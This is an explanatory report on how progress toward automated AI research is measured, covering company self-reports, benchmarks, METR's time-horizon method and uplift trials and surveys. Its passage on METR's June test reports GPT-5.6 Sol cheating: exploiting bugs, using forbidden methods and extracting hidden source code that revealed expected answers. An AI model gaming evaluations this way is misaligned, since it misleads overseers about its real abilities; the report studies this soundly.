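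OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch's list. Research and infrastructure code was still the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction. One team used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments but stopped because so few came. So agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, while people still decide what to investigate.

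OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two new models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their main ideas. Memories of who thought of what are unreliable, and an agent's suggestion is easy to forget once it works. Even so, here too, choosing ideas looks much less automated than testing them.

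Another OpenAI question comes close to Cotra's definition of parity. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. At parity, they would have given up the whole team. The staff therefore seem to think people still matter considerably more than agents, although a hypothetical question about one's own team is weak evidence about a whole company.

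### What outsiders could check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing themselves. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), have proposed fourteen measures of automation and its effects. Outsiders could estimate some of these, or governments could collect them. They argue that no single measure is enough because each can change for reasons other than automation. Four of the measures concern how a company uses its people and money.

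| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less time writing code, more time checking it | New safety rules may also require more checking |
| Researcher headcount | Fewer people for the same progress | Cheaper research may lead a company to hire more |
| Distribution of computing power | A larger share for AI agents doing research | Careless use of agents also raises the share |
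| Capital's share of R&D spending | More money for computers relative to pay | Larger training runs have the same effect |

Capital's share is the easiest to calculate. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 89%, though no work has been automated. Separating the cost of research agents from the cost of training would help. For OpenAI's median researcher, agent use of $2,400 a day at list prices comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which is significant relative to a salary, though the agents probably cost OpenAI less than that.

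Chan and colleagues think third parties could start to estimate two measures from public sources, headcount and the distribution of computing power. Job profiles, for example, give a rough count of researchers. Outside estimates of computing power are likely to be coarser, because a company's public spending doesn't show whether a chip was used to train a model or run an agent.

Measuring researchers' time and capital's share requires a company's cooperation. Outsiders could design the time-tracking software and surveys, but they would depend on employees to use them. For capital's share and the distribution of computing power, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, which could publish industry totals without exposing any one company. Capital's share is probably the hardest of the four measures to misreport, because an auditor could check spending against invoices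 and payroll. Time records are easier to misreport, since only the researcher knows whether they spent an afternoon thinking or waiting for an agent.

Outsiders would need access to the underlying records to verify Anthropic's index and OpenAI's success rates. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that they will monitor measures like these. The evaluators could draw their own sample of work, rate it without seeing Claude's ratings, and then compare the two sets of ratings. Evaluators could check OpenAI's classifier by asking researchers whether the tasks it marked as successes had worked.

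Outside review can change how much weight a company's claim deserves. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the case about automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The case relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate R&D before fully automating it.

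METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, results for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". This agrees with Anthropic's finding that no work had reached level 5. Readers cannot repeat the check because of Anthropic's redactions, but METR lists the kinds of evidence behind its conclusions, including those it could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access did not settle what the records meant.

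## What do narrow benchmarks show about the milestones?

Benchmarks show that AI can do long, difficult technical tasks when someone else sets the goal and a program can check the result. They show much less about whether AI could do research alone, because researchers must also choose goals and interpret unclear results. In an Anthropic test in April 2026, AI made a piece of training code about 52 times faster. A few months later, agents tried to answer two open research questions from start to finish, and expert graders rejected both papers.

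### What makes benchmarks cheap

Once somebody has written a benchmark's tasks and scoring program, testing another model takes little more than computing time. Testers can test a new model on the day it comes out and compare it with every earlier model. If the tasks are public, outsiders can repeat the test.

A program can only score results it can check, so benchmark designers choose tidy tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR rated the "messiness" of the longer tasks in its test suite from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. On the same scale, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

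Benchmarks therefore leave out much of what makes intellectual work hard, such as unclear goals and the need to get two departments to agree. A researcher with ten ideas and enough computing power to test one has to choose between them. A benchmark's author has usually made such decisions before the AI starts, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how well AI would make them.

### Saturation, test set-ups and faulty items

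Scores can also mislead about the abilities that a benchmark does cover. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra missed about one problem, so even a much better model could hardly score higher on this benchmark.

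The rise from 5% to 97.6% is also hard to translate into progress towards a milestone. Each problem has a known answer, and a mathematician has already decided that it is worth solving. A model that solves them all may still be poor at finding new questions.

The test set-up can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, whose rules and aim the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, while the best model scored 0.5% when the games came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and a task. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model retains during a long session.

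The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the other harness better shows what Astra can do with good supporting software. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but the foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its caution is reasonable, since even a perfect score would not show how well Astra does work unlike these games.

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with tests that check whether a solution works. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution,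 a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores. Faulty tests and leaked problems distort scores in opposite directions and by unknown amounts, so nobody can simply correct the total. OpenAI also found faulty items when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. Mathematics benchmarks contain faulty problems too, and Epoch's correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

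### How METR measures time horizons

Saturation makes it hard to follow progress over several years, because each replacement benchmark has a new scale. METR proposed a common scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It judges the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. This length is the system's time horizon. METR calculates it in four steps:

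1. Skilled people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits ratios. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.
2. The AI attempts each task several times, usually six, and a program scores each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the 50% and 80% time horizons.

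One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths, with the results below.

| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% |
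| 1 hour | 15 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% |

The curve fits these results exactly when h is one hour and k is 1. The model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Real results are less regular, so the fitted curve misses some of them.

The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI can work alone. An AI usually finishes much sooner when it succeeds. The model's chance of success also varies between one-hour tasks, so it is not 50% on every one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

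The people who set the human times were professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they were new to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much faster, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. Most of the tasks are also in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

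### Where the trend stands

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to speed up. In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, which gave a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024 (METR, 2026). In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at about four months.

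| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These figures come from different versions of METR's analysis, so small differences between them mean little. For example, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the older set of tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

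The newest values are much less certain than the older ones. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, because few of them are that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that the human times for long tasks are also more often guessed than measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

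Cheating makes the measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. It exploited bugs or used forbidden methods instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

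| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

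The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task that many people failed look too easy. An error that makes all the human times too short by the same factor lowers every horizon by that factor but doesn't change the doubling time.

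Errors that differ between short and long tasks could still distort the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration around 2024 but can't explain the growth since then.

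*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results. METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help with the 16-hour ceiling, but the times humans need to complete them are partly estimates, which adds a different source of error.

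### Is a 50% success rate enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate is too low a bar. An employer would not keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was about three hours, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same logistic curve held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about four minutes.

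METR says it does not publish 99% horizons because measuring a 1% failure rate takes many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could account for all the failures. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

If METR is right about that, requiring a higher success rate delays the date at which models reach each horizon length but doesn't change the speed of progress. With a doubling time of four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about ten months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it after about two and a half years. But nobody has measured the 99% horizon, and rare failures may have different causes from common ones. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days' work dependably, but weaker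 against using the 50% horizon to track progress.

How much reliability matters also depends on the work. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, but under full automation of AI R&D, no human would check the results.

Records from AI companies suggest that agents succeed much less often on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on in-house tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. It finds that METR's trend would predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, based on the models' scores on a capabilities index.

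The two kinds of horizon measure different things, because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well and may do in 20 minutes what would take METR's newcomers several hours. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to ten times for this reason, but the gaps he finds are three or four times larger than that. OpenAI's gap would be even wider if he had not raised the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

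The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on real work was probably around two hours. That is roughly eight times Naam's 80% figure, whereas Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon. Task length therefore seems to affect success less on OpenAI's own tasks than on METR's. An agent can fail at a ten-minute request because it misunderstood what the researcher wanted, which METR's clear instructions mostly prevent.

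### Tests of AI research

Because AI R&D is one of the milestones, several groups have built benchmarks from AI research tasks. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a program run faster, which human experts attempted with the same tools as the AI agents. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 could try out ideas very quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

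OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) required agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. The original authors helped break each paper into small results that a grader could check, more than 8,000 in all. The best agent scored 21%. On a subset of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested were much weaker than today's.

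Anthropic tests its models by giving them code that trains a small AI model and asking them to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made it about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The score has no fixed maximum, so it can keep rising after a percentage score would have saturated. But a 52-fold speed-up doesn't necessarily take 13 times as much work as a fourfold one, since each further improvement may be easier or harder than the last. The task is also unusually convenient for an AI, which can run the code after every change, see whether the time has fallen, and keep the changes that help.

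*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them such a number to improve. It took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is getting data that no longer resembles what it has seen before. The papers were unpublished when the experiment began, so the agents could not look up the answers.

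For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full internet access. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. One or two of the original authors then graded each paper as a reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1, both clear rejections.

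The agents handled the engineering very well. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to deal with logistical problems, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled those of the original researchers.

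Their judgement was much worse. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets, then dropped those ideas when the first results were disappointing. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called a huge leap. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

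The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. None of the agents' roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in an acceptance. But the self-reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though, because the faults were basic and AI reviewers had noticed many of them too. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with a different model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and different agent software (OpenAI's own), and saw nearly all the same failures.

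### From engineering to judgement

Anthropic's training-code task and the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues both involve AI research, but they require different decisions. Anthropic had already decided what to improve in the training-code task, and the agent could use a timer to check whether a change had worked. In the Kirgis experiment, the agent had to decide which ideas were worth testing properly, what would count as evidence, and when to give up. RE-Bench and most of the tasks behind METR's time horizons don't require those decisions either. High scores on such benchmarks are good evidence that AI can automate much of the engineering in AI R&D, but weak evidence that it could run the research.

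How much this matters for the pace of AI progress depends on where the progress comes from. If companies improve their models mostly by optimising things they can measure, such as training speed or a benchmark score, agents with poor judgement could still do a large share of the valuable work. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, people will remain the bottleneck for longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier AI development depends on each.

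AI reviewers might also help agents to improve. Developers can train a model on any task they can score reliably, so a reviewer that could tell good research from bad would let them train models to do research much as they already train them to code. The experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have judged them correctly.

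METR's November update included tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of them useful. It also quotes METR's ratings, which rose from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Saying that none were useful may therefore understate how well the newest models did, and these are newer than the models Kirgis and colleagues tested. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

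METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on this kind of work will remain hard to establish. An expert has to read each result, and experts may disagree about what a good result looks like.

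## Do AI tools make people faster, and can experiments still tell?

AI tools probably make many programmers faster now, but no experiment gives a reliable estimate of how much. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, so many programmers avoided working without AI that METR stopped trusting the results. Most of the recent estimates come from asking people how much faster AI makes them, and the first experiment gave good reason to doubt their answers.

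Benchmarks test what AI can do by itself, but people and AI still do most AI R&D together. The relevant measure for this kind of work is uplift, the factor by which access to AI raises a person's speed or output. An AI that can't finish a project alone might still double a researcher's output, while a more capable one might save no time if people have to check everything it does.

### METR's 2025 trial

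A randomized controlled trial assigns tasks or people by chance to AI or no AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so a clear difference in average time is probably due to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe such a trial, which METR ran with 16 developers of open-source software. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had five steps:

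1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on the task.
4. The developer did the task, usually while recording the screen, and submitted the code for the project's normal review.
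5. The developer reported how much time the task had taken, including any changes after the review.

Developers chose their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by picking smaller tasks when they could use it. Counting lines of code would have been less reliable, because developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, and that would have looked like a gain.

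On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could also work without AI if they thought it would not help. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the forecasts from the second step.

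The developers had expected AI to save time, and after the trial they still thought it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table converts all the answers to the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
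| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. What they misjudged was the effect of AI.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

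Critics of the trial point out that many of the developers had little practice with the tools, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount, and that nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This makes inexperience a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because 16 developers are too few for precise comparisons between subgroups. Developers with several hundred hours of practice might also have done better.

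Another criticism is that the developers knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues agree that this probably contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on tasks that developers knew more about. Developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. AI could help much more with starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and the trial provides no evidence against this.

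The main reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to current work is that the tools are now old. The developers used some of the best models of the time, but Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable AI could speed up even these developers on these projects. Leading models' 50% time horizons grew roughly twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason for caution about newer claims.

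### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Negative numbers in the table mean that AI saved time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
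| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. AI seems to have slowed the returning developers down at first and sped them up later, but the ten who came back may differ from the six who did not.

METR thinks the trial probably underestimated how much time AI saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

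Holding tasks back biases the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | 36% |
| All six with small savings, two with large savings | 32 | 23.6 | 26% |
| Only the six with small savings | 24 | 21.6 | 10% |

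The coin flip works in every row, and each estimate is correct for the tasks that the developer submitted. But only the estimate in the first row applies to all of the developer's work. Developers who refuse to take part cause the same problem. If AI saves one developer 10% of their time and another 60%, the average is 35%, but the trial's estimate will be 10% if the second developer doesn't take part.

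Some participants also failed to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This makes the finished tasks in the two groups differ in difficulty, which the coin flip should prevent. Suppose four tasks take 2, 2, 2 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves each time. The average should fall from four hours to two. But if developers give up on ten-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI is also two hours, and AI seems to save no time. Researchers can use developers' forecasts to adjust for each task's difficulty, but the adjustment is only as good as the forecasts.

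Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they ran several AI agents at once. Someone supervising two tasks during the same two hours might record two hours for each, doubling the apparent time.

METR's view that the true savings were larger assumes that developers knew which tasks AI would help with most. The first trial gave reason to doubt this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), gives the assumption some support. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had forecast large savings, so their forecasts seem to have contained some information, though 12% is not a large saving. The data can't show how much AI would have helped with the tasks that developers held back.

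### Replacements for the trial

METR listed six other ways to study the effect of AI on programmers. Each avoids some of the trial's problems but usually introduces a new one.

| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | A short experiment may not resemble normal work |
| Fixed tasks chosen by researchers | Developers cannot hold tasks back | The tasks are not the developers' own work |
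| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More developers may refuse, and effects are harder to detect |
| Records of everyday AI use | Plenty of data on real work | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and flexible | People misjudge the effect of AI |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No need for people to give up AI | No direct measurement of the effect on people |

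Effects are harder to detect when each developer works only with AI or only without it, because some developers are much faster than others. In a trial with 16 developers, a few fast ones in the same group could determine the result. METR's original design largely avoided this problem because each developer did some tasks with AI and some without.

METR does not seem to have published another trial since February. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says newer models materially speed up developers, but calls the trial method unreliable. Companies could run their own trials, though Chan and colleagues think these take much more effort than staff surveys.

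METR has tried using records of everyday work instead. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR then compared these estimates with the time staff had spent, which it calculated by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

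By this measure, AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR treats these numbers as soft upper limits on the real uplift. It had only 34 human estimates to check the judge against, and the judge usually gave longer times than people did. The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours of work in eight, an uplift of 2.5 rather than four.

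The employee with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials timed each task separately, so they may have missed some of the benefit of working this way. But running more agents can also mean doing more work of little importance. Of eight sampled code changes, the person who made them said three and a half were work they would not have done without AI.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

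People change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheap, so the question of how much faster they have become has more than one correct answer. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work people did before they had it.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their total output has become.

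Suppose a programmer works ten hours a day and spends half the time writing documents and half coding features. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a feature takes five, so the programmer finishes five documents and one feature a day. AI then cuts the time for a feature to one hour but doesn't help with documents. If the programmer still divides the day equally, they now finish five documents and five features.

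The old day's work took ten hours and would take six with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 10/6, or about 1.7. The new day's work takes ten hours with AI and would have taken 30 without it, so uplift on new tasks is 30/10, or 3.

Uplift in value depends on how useful the extra features are. In METR's version of this example, value is √(documents × features), so each extra feature adds less value than the last unless the number of documents also grows. Value rises from √5 to √25, a factor of about 2.2. The table compares this case with one where AI only halves the time for a feature.

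| Kind of uplift | Features twice as fast | Features five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| New tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Uplift on old tasks understates the value of AI because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overstates the value because it assumes that the programmer would have made all five features by hand without AI. The differences grow as AI becomes much better at some tasks than at others.

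The gap is widest for tasks that nobody would have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed the rest of the time. The uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. If the website is worth one and a half times what the researcher would otherwise have done in those hours, the value of the week's work rises by only 5%.

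Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write in *Formal Uplift* that one of them began making apps for his own use once Claude could build a working one from a single request. He now saves months of work on each app, but he had made essentially none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. This reasoning gives only a range of values. If an app would have taken 300 hours and now takes one, it is probably worth more to him than one hour's work and less than 300.

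Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. This is plausible for people who can choose their own projects, but growth figures also include many people who hardly use AI.

The usual order, with value between the other two, also assumes people choose tasks sensibly. If they overestimate how much AI helps, or use it because it is fun, they may move to less valuable work. Value could then rise by less than the uplift on old tasks, or fall.

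### METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Reported speed gains should be higher than value gains if people count time saved on work they would not otherwise have done.

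Answers to the value questions show how much the wording matters. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months for last month's work should answer "half" to the last question, but respondents' answers did not match in this way.

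The respondents may also differ from technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. A low response rate can hide a large bias. For example, if 250 of 1,000 workers are enthusiastic about AI, and 5% of the enthusiasts but only 1% of the others respond, then a quarter of the workers will provide more than 60% of the roughly 20 responses. Sending more invitations would make the result more precise but would not remove this bias.

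Even people in a representative sample can misjudge how much AI helps them. Respondents to the 2026 survey thought that AI had already made them 1.3 times as productive in March 2025 as they would have been without it. At about that time, METR's first trial found that AI slowed a different group of programmers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the survey, perhaps because they remembered that trial, although they may also do different work or have overcorrected.

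METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Developers in the first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a speed of 1.25 times normal, when their actual speed was 0.84 times normal. If the 2026 survey respondents made the same proportional error, their real median speed-up would be about two rather than three. But nobody has measured the error again, and people who have used AI for longer may judge their speed more accurately.

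METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the employees using the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but they didn't have to give up any. To test how much people value AI, METR suggests that researchers ask people how much money they would want for giving it up, then take it away from some of them.

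### Anthropic's staff surveys

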